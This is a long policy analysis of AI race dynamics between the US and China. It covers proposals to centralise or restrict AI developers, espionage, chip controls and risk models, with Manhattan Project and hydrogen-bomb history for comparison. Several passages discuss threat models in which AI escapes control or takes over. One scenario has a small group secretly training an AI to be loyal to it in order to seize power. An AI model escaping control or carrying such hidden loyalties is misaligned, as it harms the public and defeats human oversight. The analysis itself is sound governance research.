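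Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs in three steps. They first lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because they think racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. If racing doubled the pace of development, for example, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaced it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model would also help little if a government felt unable to stop. After this change, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does.

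They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not be decisive. An AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 without dominating one at level 29. A long lead is also hard to keep, since spies can steal a model. When the paper appeared in 2025, AI companies generally reached level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 would stop a determined state. With the lower value, racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which turns the game into a trust dilemma.

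Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race, and that a government that races makes others more likely to do so. They take no position on what a government should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. Their view matters for the argument from state motives because fear of one rival may be enough to start a race, even when that rival had no plan to join.

#### Is China racing to superintelligence?

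Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that a race has begun. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and they note that China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which Rendall and colleagues compare with past cases in which groups with special access to information exaggerated a foreign threat because they benefited from competition.

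*Against racing to AGI* had described other signs the year before. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers were still moving between laboratories and countries, and developers were publishing many of their best models.

This evidence makes a full national mobilisation in China look unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a small secret project, which would leave few public signs. The two papers are not independent, since they share two authors and both rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh. China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 does not prove that it is racing to superintelligence, since a government can want that lead for its economy. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted.

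### Why a government might be more careful than a company

A company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion risks an accident that would cost the public $10 trillion, its owners can lose at most a tenth of that. A government has reason to care about all the damage in its own country, though not necessarily about damage abroad, so it has a stronger motive to avoid accidents too large for a company to pay for. This difference mostly disappears for a disaster that would kill everyone, because the company's owners would die too.

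Governments may not act on this motive. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. That makes a preventive war less likely, but it also makes the danger of losing control easier to underestimate. They also quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. So a government may count more of the harm from an accident than a company would, and still take the risk because it considers a rival's victory comparably harmful.

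Unlike a company, a government can make laws. If competition leads its domestic developers to neglect safety, it can impose the same requirements on all of them. No authority can do that to sovereign states, so a government programme could end the race at home without changing the international one.

Governments can, however, sign treaties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that severe economic sanctions could deter cheating, although they admit that concrete proposals for enforcement are scarce. Jervis recommends dividing a large agreement into small steps, so that each side can check whether the other has kept its word before risking more. Two governments could, for instance, agree to a limit for three months and renew it only after an inspection. This would offer less protection if a single breach could bring a decisive advantage.

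*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Rivals that cannot agree on a limit might still share safety methods, because no state benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that block the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

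Politics can also stop a programme that a company would have continued. Jervis expects a state with pressing needs at home to react less strongly to a rival, because it gives up more with every dollar it spends on arms. Public agencies are also less permanent than Kaufman's figures suggest. His method missed any agency that the government had both created and abolished between 1923 and 1973. David Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), tracked agencies from their creation and found that about 62 percent of those set up between 1946 and 1997 had since ended. Political turnover was an important cause. An American AI programme might therefore end under the next president, although it would be harder to end than an ordinary agency if the entire political class saw it as essential to national survival.

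These replies give reasons to expect a milder race between states, but most of them would apply whether the government had one rival or five. Only the point about treaties gives much reason to prefer fewer rivals.

### What a government's fear responds to

The value of removing a competitor depends on what drives the government's programme. The government may fear the number of rivals or how close the nearest one is. Domestic interests could also keep the programme going regardless of either.

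In Jervis's account of arms races, a race settles down if each side answers a rival's increase with a smaller increase of its own, because the responses keep shrinking. Suppose every government wants 10 units of AI effort for its own purposes and adds 0.4 units for each unit of rival effort that it fears. The table shows the level of effort at which each government would settle.

| What each government responds to | No rivals | One rival | Two rivals | Three rivals |
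|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effort of all rivals added together | 10 | 16.7 | 50 | No limit |
| The effort of the strongest rival | 10 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

If governments react to all their rivals combined, removing any one of them lowers the risk a great deal. If they react only to the strongest, the risk stays the same until the last rival leaves. The same is true if they divide their attention equally among their rivals, as Deutsch and Singer suggested.

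Jervis gives some support for adding rivals up, since he writes that a state's fear depends partly on how many enemies it expects to fight at once. He quotes Winston Churchill, who worried that Britain's enemies might gain the use of small countries' warships through purchase, diplomacy or force. The equivalent in AI would be a smaller country that gave China its chips, researchers or models. A distant third programme that gave China no such help would probably add little to American fears. Advocates of an American programme talk almost entirely about China, which suggests they are watching the strongest rival.

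The number of developers can affect the risk of accidents even if it does not affect anyone's fear. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. More projects make it more likely that at least one developer is reckless enough to build something the others would have judged too dangerous. That is a reason to keep newcomers out, but doing so would not necessarily make the leading governments slow down.

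There is stronger support for the view that risk depends on how far apart the competitors are than for the view that it depends on how many there are. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would be catastrophic. Aschenbrenner, who proposes using part of the American lead to work on safety, also assumes that a government far enough ahead would slow down.

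But a government may not trust its lead to last. Katzke and Futerman point out that espionage could let rivals keep pace with an American project however fast it advanced. Trump insisted in September 2026 that the United States was leading China "and all others", yet he still played down calls for a slowdown. A lead of a few months may be too short to reassure anyone, and the people Qian interviewed in Washington gave some reason to suspect that no lead would be long enough.

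These explanations predict different behaviour. If governments respond to the number of rivals, the race should ease when a weak third country drops out. If they respond to the gap between themselves and their rivals, its exit would change little, but a longer lead would slow the leader down. If domestic politics and contracts sustain the programme, it would continue at much the same pace even after its last serious rival gave up.

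## Whether merging or shutting out developers would calm the international race

A merger of the leading American AI companies would end their rivalry and could lengthen the American lead over China. The Chinese government might also see the merger as a national bid for dominance and respond with its own. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine both possibilities in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for the research institute Forethought. They consider centralising development either by merging all Western AGI projects or by closing all but the leading one. In practice they treat the West as the United States, and they count Google DeepMind as American because most of its data centres are there.

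### One American project against China

With a single project, no American company could overtake another, but Hadshar and Davidson expect a smaller domestic benefit than this suggests. Teams inside the project might still compete, and a government could restrain several companies by regulating them instead of merging them. Competition can also improve safety. Companies have reason to look for faults in each other's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them. A critic in the online discussion replied that such "races to the top" had not been visible in the previous year, when companies had published little safety research that competitors could use in their products.

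The effect on the international race depends largely on the size of the American lead. Hadshar and Davidson assume that a country further ahead has less reason to hurry, so faster American progress now could allow slower progress later. Pooling American companies' chips would speed up their work, but China could pool its chips too.

In an invented example, three equal American companies are each 12 months from AGI, and six equal Chinese companies are each 18 months away. As in Gan's model of AI development, a project needs four times the computing power to double its pace. Pooling their chips would then make the American companies about 1.7 times as fast and the Chinese companies about 2.4 times as fast.

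| | US reaches AGI (months) | China reaches AGI (months) | American lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Only the US merges | 6.9 | 18 | 11.1 |
| Only the US merges, and bureaucracy costs it 40% of its pace | 11.5 | 18 | 6.5 |
| Both merge | 6.9 | 7.3 | 0.4 |

If both countries merge their companies, the American lead almost disappears because China has more companies to combine. Everyone also has less time for safety research than before. The example leaves out what Chinese companies learn from American ones, but it illustrates Hadshar and Davidson's warning that China might centralise more efficiently than the United States.

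China could also try to slow the American project down. Hadshar and Davidson mention a blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* adds that, in an extreme case, China might strike first. A longer lead can therefore alarm the country that is behind, even if it reassures the leader. Rendall and colleagues note that scholars since Thucydides have counted uneven growth and the resulting shifts of power among the causes of war.

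How strongly China would react depends partly on what it is doing now. A report by the American think tank CNAS (2026) distinguishes pursuing AGI from promoting useful but less capable AI. If China mainly wants useful AI, it could redirect a lot of money and talent towards AGI if an American project frightened it, but if it is already pursuing AGI at full speed, it would have less left to add.

Hadshar and Davidson allow that a merger would calm the race in one case, if China lacked the chips to respond. This is a serious possibility, because American computing power is between seven and 16 times China's. A closed American project would also publish less for Chinese developers to learn from. But even then, the United States might not use its longer lead to slow down. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would find a later pause harder to defend at home.

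#### Would a merger slow the work down?

Readers of the version on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, disagreed about how fast a single project would move. John Wentworth thought Hadshar and Davidson had missed the most important effect, which was that centralisation would slow progress enormously. Commenters discussed nuclear fusion, where supporters of one large reactor design won most of the government money for about half a century. On one reading, this kept scientists from finding better designs. Another commenter thought the field had centralised because fusion was difficult. The Manhattan Project did move quickly, but it is a poor comparison because hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it.

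Davidson accepted that a slowdown could count in favour of a merger if researchers used the time to make AI safe. He preferred deliberate safety work to bureaucracy that delays everything and makes the project less competent. A slower American project would also give China time to catch up, unless China slowed too.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that nobody should be confident that centralisation would be good. They tentatively guess that it would intensify the race with China and do more harm than good overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. They also think that how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

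### One target for spies, or several

A lead is worth less if a rival can steal it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer, and argues that the present arrangement therefore cannot continue. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim, but it explains why many supporters of a national project talk about security as much as speed.

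A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government could protect it the way it protects military secrets. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would have more staff to bribe and more buildings to enter. Hadshar and Davidson point out that the government could instead impose strict security on several companies.

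One commenter used invented numbers to illustrate the risk of theft. In the example, spies have a 50 percent chance of stealing from a single project. If they divide their effort among three companies, their chance against each falls to 33 percent, but their chance of stealing from at least one is 70 percent. With these numbers, the single project is safer only if the extra attacks it attracts do not raise the spies' chance above 70 percent.

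Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to do more to stop weak thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and a strong motive to keep trying. A reader objected that harder theft would also take China more resources, and so should deter it too. It would somewhat, but a government that expected superintelligence to decide its future would commit very large resources to stealing it. Better security therefore seems more likely to keep out terrorists and small states than to calm the race between the two largest powers.

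### More projects as more chances of disaster

Extra developers could raise the risk even if none of them hurried. Another critic compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. If each project has an independent 5 percent chance of producing an AI that escapes control, the chance of at least one escape is 14 percent with three projects and 23 percent with five. The critic wanted developers to make as few draws as possible and to use each safe AI for safety research before anyone drew again.

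This benefit, unlike the effect on racing, does not depend on how China reacts. With three American and three Chinese projects, the chance would be 26 percent. Merging the three American projects would lower it to 19 percent, provided the merged project built fewer dangerous models. If it trained as many different models as the three companies had, the chance would not fall.

Davidson answered that one good project might protect everyone. It could find and share a reliable way to control powerful AI, show by experiment that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, or develop safety practices that competitors could feasibly adopt. The critic gave the first a 75 percent chance of making a meaningful difference if it happened, but gave the second only 30 percent and the third 20 percent.

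Their disagreement depends on whether a safe AI can stop a dangerous one. Suppose each project has a 40 percent chance of building a safe AI, independently of the others:

| What a good outcome requires | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| At least one safe AI | 40% | 92% |
| No unsafe AI | 40% | 1% |

More projects are a great advantage in the first row and a disaster in the second. The critic thinks the second row is more realistic, since killing people is easier than protecting them. Davidson expects good projects to matter more for the next few years, but accepts that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end civilisation. In reality, the contrast between the rows would be smaller because developers copy one another's methods and so tend to make the same mistakes.

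### When slowing down at home raises the global risk

A merged American project could at least slow down without losing customers to an American rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how much of this advantage remains when a foreign competitor six months behind keeps racing.

In Gan's model, one foreign rival removes most of the benefit of coordinating at home. Without a rival, a common rule lowers the risk from 75 to 6 percent. But if a foreign rival is racing, it would overtake the Americans after about 13.6 months if they kept to the slow pace set by that rule. The best constant share of computing power the Americans can give to capability research and still stay ahead is 2.5 percent. The global risk is then 57 percent, compared with 80 percent if both countries race.

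Some slowdowns raise the global risk. Two examples are a ceiling on the risk that a company may take each month and a rule that developers may use only models that are some months old in their research. The AI Futures Project has proposed such a ceiling, for example at 1 percent as judged by outside assessors (Gan 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). If the follower's danger is ignored, the ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's AI from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the rule on older models lowers it to 68 percent. When the follower's danger is included, the global risk rises from 80 percent to 97 percent under the ceiling and to 87 percent under the rule on older models.

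The reason is when they slow the leader down:

1. AI speeds up its own development. At full speed, the leader makes half of its progress in the last three months of the 18-month takeoff, and three quarters of the danger lies in that half.
2. Both rules delay the leader mostly at this late stage, when its models are already very capable.
3. The follower, which has no such rule, draws level during the delay. Its safety knowledge grows only half as fast as the leader's does at full speed. The world then has two very dangerous AI programmes instead of one.

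An early or steady slowdown has the opposite effect. The table shows global risk in percent, broken down by where the catastrophe begins. The last column gives the results without an assumption discussed below.

| What the leader does | Global risk | From the leader | From the follower | Global risk if the follower always finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80 | 67 | 13 | 99 |
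| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97 | 49 | 47 | 99 |
| Uses only older models for research | 87 | 51 | 36 | 97 |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41 | 11 | 31 | 86 |
| Pauses for the first 12 months and does safety research | 29 | 19 | 10 | 94 |

The first four columns assume that all danger ends when either country completes its development, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to defend everyone. The last column assumes that the follower continues until it has finished too. In that case the ceiling does no extra harm, but hardly anything else helps much. The finding that domestic rules can backfire therefore depends on the strong assumption that the leader's victory makes the world safe.

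In Gan's model, the follower also keeps to a fixed path, neither speeding up in fear of an American project nor slowing down when the Americans do. But its safety work greatly affects the risk. In one variant where both countries finish, a steady American slowdown leaves a 90 percent risk. That would fall to 51 percent if the follower did safety research as well as the leader, or to 35 percent if it instead adopted half of the leader's safety progress. Helping a rival with safety could therefore protect the United States more than another merger at home.

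### Whether outsiders can be kept out

If a merger leaves the foreign rival in place, a government can try to hold that rival back. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American policy came to rely on chips as the chokepoint, and technology leaders, investors and foundations apparently shaped the government's thinking. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies that such a policy would restrain, argues in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because AI will soon help authoritarian governments repress their citizens and could alter the balance of power.

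Gan estimates the effect of different restrictions while the leader pauses for as long as it can stay ahead. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly as chip controls might, adds 1.3 months to the 12 months it needs to catch up and lowers the global risk by about 5 percentage points. Halving the flow of ideas from the leader adds 2.9 months and lowers the risk by about 11 points. Keeping research secret looks more effective here because the follower relies heavily on the leader's ideas. Gan does not consider the cost of these measures or whether they are feasible.

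Chip controls are currently feasible because a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. Barnett thinks a way to make them without huge factories is unlikely to appear soon, since new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. Finding chips that companies have already sold is much harder. Smuggled chips leave no reliable records. Smaller countries are also quickly acquiring more chips through legal sales, although most chips are still in American data centres.

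The controls may also weaken the chokepoint they depend on. A country that cannot rely on foreign chips has a reason to build its own factories, as China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 suggests. If China succeeded, the supply chain would be less concentrated and an agreement to count new chips would be harder to enforce.

#### Cheaper training and copied models

Even perfect chip controls would buy only a limited time, because training keeps getting cheaper. At the rates Barnett cites, a threefold to sixtyfold saving each year, an outsider could match a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today after this many years:

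| Chips the outsider has | Slow estimate | Fast estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 1.7 |

The outsider would match today's model, but not the models the leaders had built in the meantime with the same improvements. Cheaper training may therefore leave only a few competitors at the frontier while many more actors become able to cause a particular kind of harm. Better methods for training one model across several small clusters would also help outsiders, and both frontier companies and smaller groups are publishing research on them.

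Stealing a model's weights would let an outsider skip the training. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that a thief needs only one copy, and that governments find AI harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because developers work in commercial data centres. It cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a foreign power obtains the weights of a model called Agent-2, followed by a sprint to copy and expand it. A false rumour that a rival is close to AGI could set off a similar sprint.

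Some companies publish their models' weights, so no one needs to steal them, and in early December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the frontier. Downloading such a model does not by itself make someone a frontier competitor. But Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could produce rapid progress just by running, without another large training run. Publishing that kind of model could create new developers as well as new users.

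#### The argument for acting early

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett uses these trends to argue more broadly that governments are gradually losing the ability to restrain AI. He lists 15 ways this could happen and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. These are continued efficiency gains, a new and cheaper way of building AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can survive on its own. He rates six others, including the spread of chips, as difficult to reverse.

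Political changes could also end the opportunity for an agreement. Businesses and armies may come to depend on AI, and developers may become rich enough to block restrictions. An agreement between the United States and China would cover less of the world if more countries stopped following either of them.

Barnett thinks governments may notice that they have waited too long only after it has happened. He therefore recommends steps that would not stop development now:

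- New AI chips should contain a tamper-resistant device that reports their location, and should not work without it.
- Chip makers should sell less to small buyers, who could rent computing power in large data centres instead.
- Governments should export chipmaking machines only to countries likely to accept future inspections.
- Developers should report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips.

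He expects these measures to have relatively small downsides. He argues about the direction of change but gives no date or probability for the loss of control, so readers cannot estimate from his argument how much a year's delay would matter. He is also mainly arguing for keeping future restraint possible. Keeping Brazil or a terrorist group from training a frontier model would make an agreement between the United States and China easier to maintain, but it would not give the two governments a reason to sign one.

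The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that non-proliferation is the right aim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable AI is already widespread and that governments could not enforce strict limits on it. They also think that relying on a few developers makes society fragile, because a single failure or leak could defeat the strategy. They would put more effort into resilience, for example by improving computer security and controls on materials for biological weapons.

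Barnett and these critics agree that keeping developers out gets harder over time, but they draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about the danger. A world with many developers is manageable if defenders can usually repair the damage, and in that case the controls do more harm than good. But if one model can cause an irreparable catastrophe, even a few years without new entrants may be worth large sacrifices.

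### What success would cost

If a government merged its own developers and shut out the rest, one organisation would control a very powerful technology. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a government project might take up so much computing power that nobody else could train frontier models, even without a formal ban. It also warns that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than leaving development to companies would.

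Hadshar and Davidson describe several ways such a project would gain power. No outside competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose its mistakes. It could keep its best models to itself, since it would not need to sell them to stay ahead. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could, because a president has limited time to deal with each company. In the worst case, a small group could secretly train the AI to be loyal to the group and use it to take over the country.

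Good design could reduce these dangers. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to the initial training and safety testing of models, which many private companies would then adapt and sell. The companies would compete for customers without racing to train the next model. But the government could drop these limits whenever it wanted, while a company with rivals has to sell its services to survive. A commenter on the LessWrong version worried that the Trump administration would put someone in charge who neither understood nor cared about the risks.

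Another reader objected that concentrated power matters only if people keep control of the AI. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that centralisation would do much to prevent an AI takeover, and they put the danger from misaligned AI below 10 percent. On that estimate, even a merger that removed the whole danger would lower the risk by less than ten percentage points, and a similar increase in the chance of permanent dictatorship could outweigh that benefit. Someone who starts from Gan's estimate of 75 percent would see a much larger possible benefit from a merger and might accept the political danger.

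A government can get involved without a merger. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading developers would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge under government leadership. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* replies that AI may resemble a general input to thousands of products more than a single weapon, so governments could protect military uses without controlling the whole industry. Hadshar and Davidson also mention defence contracts and partnerships with several companies. They add that high training costs need not lead to a monopoly, because two projects can survive if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training.

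Some people support public ownership for reasons other than a race with China. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that public AI could follow democratic values instead of profit. A secret national project would be a poor way to achieve this. An article in Lawfare warns that such a project would concentrate power and damage public trust, just as the association with weapons damaged trust in nuclear energy.

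*AGI and World Government* (2026), a later note from Forethought, the same institute as Hadshar and Davidson's analysis, considers what would be best if the first AGI project became so powerful that it governed the world. It favours a project led by several democratic governments. A company's AI might answer only to its chief executive, and a single government might become authoritarian, whereas partners in a joint project could resist one another. The coalition could also include every important part of the chip supply chain and would have fewer potential enemies outside it. The note describes these conclusions as weakly held and does not claim to settle what would be best overall.

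Countries outside the coalition would still have reason to be afraid. According to Forethought, they might steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or attack the project before it succeeded. Forethought therefore recommends giving them a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Such assurances would be hard to believe, because a project strong enough to govern the world could break those promises as easily as it could ignore the checks on its power at home.

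## What government weapons programmes did when a rival appeared or dropped out

Several governments have run large weapons programmes while a rival entered the race, fell behind or gave up. Historians have read many of these governments' secret papers, so they can compare what leaders believed at the time with what the rival was actually doing. None of the cases isolates the effect of a change in rivals, because a war or a new technology usually arrived at about the same time.

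### The German bomb that never came

The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of the danger in August 1939, and the fear peaked in mid-1942. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German scientists had made the same progress, and he was asking for more effort on work he helped to lead.

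German scientists understood that a bomb was possible, but by mid-1942 they and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, had concluded that building one would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany kept only a modest research project on reactors. It dropped out at almost exactly the time the United States moved from research to building factories, in the effort that became the Manhattan Project.

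The Allies took more than two years to become sure of this:

- British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was going nowhere. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) puts the discovery even earlier and claims that British scientists knew by the summer.
- In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely. He would not rely on this, because nobody had explained away reports that Germany had enough raw material and had taken an early interest in the problem.
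- In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race. By June he was describing the race in the past tense.
- In November 1944 an Allied scientific mission reached Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later wrote that it found "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.
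- Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies had captured the German scientists and their materials.

The Manhattan Project did not slow down. It tested the first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and American planes bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. When he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He appears to have been the only scientist who left for this reason. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that those who stayed most often wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought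 most of his colleagues had no moral qualms. The security service forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues could not consider them.

This looks like a programme that continued after its purpose was gone. James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that spending was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring relentless investigation. Officials who had spent so much in secret had a strong reason to produce a bomb.

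But the war with Japan had already given them another reason. Roosevelt discussed using the bomb against Japan with his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, in 1943. In September 1944, two months before the discovery at Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use it there. Some leaders already had a third purpose in mind. Rotblat remembered Groves remarking in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. According to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), fear of a postwar arms race was replacing fear of Germany among the scientists.

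It is therefore unclear from Germany's withdrawal whether the Manhattan Project continued because of its own momentum or because the war was still going on. The case does show that a rival's exit may achieve little when nobody can confirm it. Groves wanted proof that there was no German bomb, and he could get it only by occupying Germany.

### One nuclear power

Japan's surrender in August 1945 allows a better test of whether momentum alone drove the programme, because the United States then had neither a wartime enemy nor a nuclear competitor. Production slowed, whereas momentum alone should have kept it near its wartime pace. Many scientists returned to their universities, and in March 1946 the authorities shut down one of the three plutonium reactors to preserve it. The United States had nine warheads in 1946 and 13 in 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of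 Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

American leaders also thought they had time. According to Houghton, scientists, intelligence officers and politicians generally agreed that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb before 1953.

Germany had dropped out of the race by the time the United States built its bomb, but the American success gave the Soviet Union a reason to start another. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small research effort into a crash programme and put Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge. Spies had already provided detailed plans of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet engineers copied them for their first weapon.

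#### The Baruch Plan

The two governments had a chance to prevent that race. In March 1946, a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous step in producing atomic energy. The United States would share its knowledge in stages as the authority was set up.

Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He wanted violators to face certain punishment, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before setting up a control system. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

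The two sides disagreed mainly about who would take the risk during the transition. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before they could check whether the Soviets were building any. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan never took effect.

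Only two governments really mattered in these talks, and only one had the weapon. Having so few parties did not help, because neither would trust the other long enough to complete the exchange. Stalin probably would not have accepted any inspections. He had decided to build a bomb before the talks began, and the American tests in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks, are unlikely to have reassured him.

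#### Growth without a competitor

The American slowdown did not last. The stockpile grew from 13 warheads in 1947 to 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, even though officials still expected the monopoly to continue for years. Tests in the spring of 1948 had shown that a better design worked, and it was easier to manufacture.

The armed forces wanted a much larger atomic weapons programme. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, President Truman wrote that they were about to propose new plants costing at least $300 million (*President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*). He asked a committee whether the expansion was necessary and how other countries would react to such a visible acceleration.

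These requests are weak evidence that a programme grows for its own reasons, because the Soviet Union, though it had no bomb, was already a feared rival with a much larger army in Europe. Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet blockade of West Berlin began in June. Atomic bombs were a cheap way to offset Soviet troops. The American government therefore had a reason to build faster even though no other country had the bomb. This is evidence against the expectation that the people running a single AI project would feel secure because nobody else has a comparable one.

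### The arrival of a second builder

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 9 September, as Burr (2019) recounts, the director of central intelligence told Truman of unusual radioactivity over the northern Pacific. The director's first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia.

Truman said in October that he would ask Congress for money to expand the plants and that the Soviet bomb had not influenced him, according to *U.S. Move To Expand Atomic Energy Facilities* (1949) in the New Zealand newspaper Chronicle (Levin). He had a motive to appear calm, but his July letter supports his claim, since the armed forces had wanted the expansion before the Soviet test. The effect of a rival is easier to see in the decision about the hydrogen bomb.

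#### The hydrogen bomb

An ordinary atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. In a hydrogen bomb, such an explosion heats and compresses a form of hydrogen until its atoms fuse, and adding more fuel makes the weapon more powerful. The hydrogen bomb had attracted little support since the war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*, but the Soviet test changed that at once. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that it had been reviewing its entire programme since the test.

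The Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort. On 30 October the General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against it, although it thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. All eight members who attended opposed the effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, and argued:

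1. The bomb could destroy hundreds of square miles, so any use of it would mean slaughtering civilians.
2. An American project would not deter the Soviets from starting their own.
3. If the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.
4. American restraint could set an example and limit how destructive war became.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, preferred to invite other nations to join a pledge. They thought it could work even without inspectors, because instruments would probably detect another country's test. They were proposing a simple, checkable limit between two rivals, but the American government never made the offer.

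The advisers' report also recommended urgent studies of how to produce more material for atomic bombs, and greater efforts to adapt those bombs for the battlefield. The advisers believed the United States could answer the Soviet test with more of the weapons it already had, without starting a new arms race.

Three of the five commissioners agreed with them, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, several prominent physicists and leading members of Congress disagreed. By the usual account of the final meeting, which lasted a few minutes, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, his advisers said they could, and he replied that there was no choice. On 31 January 1950 he directed the Commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb", until there was a satisfactory plan for international control, according to the Truman Library's *Statement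 by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950).

The United States exploded its first large hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The physicist Herbert York, first director of a laboratory founded partly to speed up the American work, nevertheless judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically right.

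There is good evidence that the Soviet Union would not have followed an American decision to hold back. Soviet physicists were studying the hydrogen bomb before Truman decided. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen an American renunciation as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the advisers' best argument was their third, that the United States could safely have waited. Truman's reported question, whether the Soviets could build the weapon, did not address how much it would matter if they built it first.

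#### What the warhead counts show

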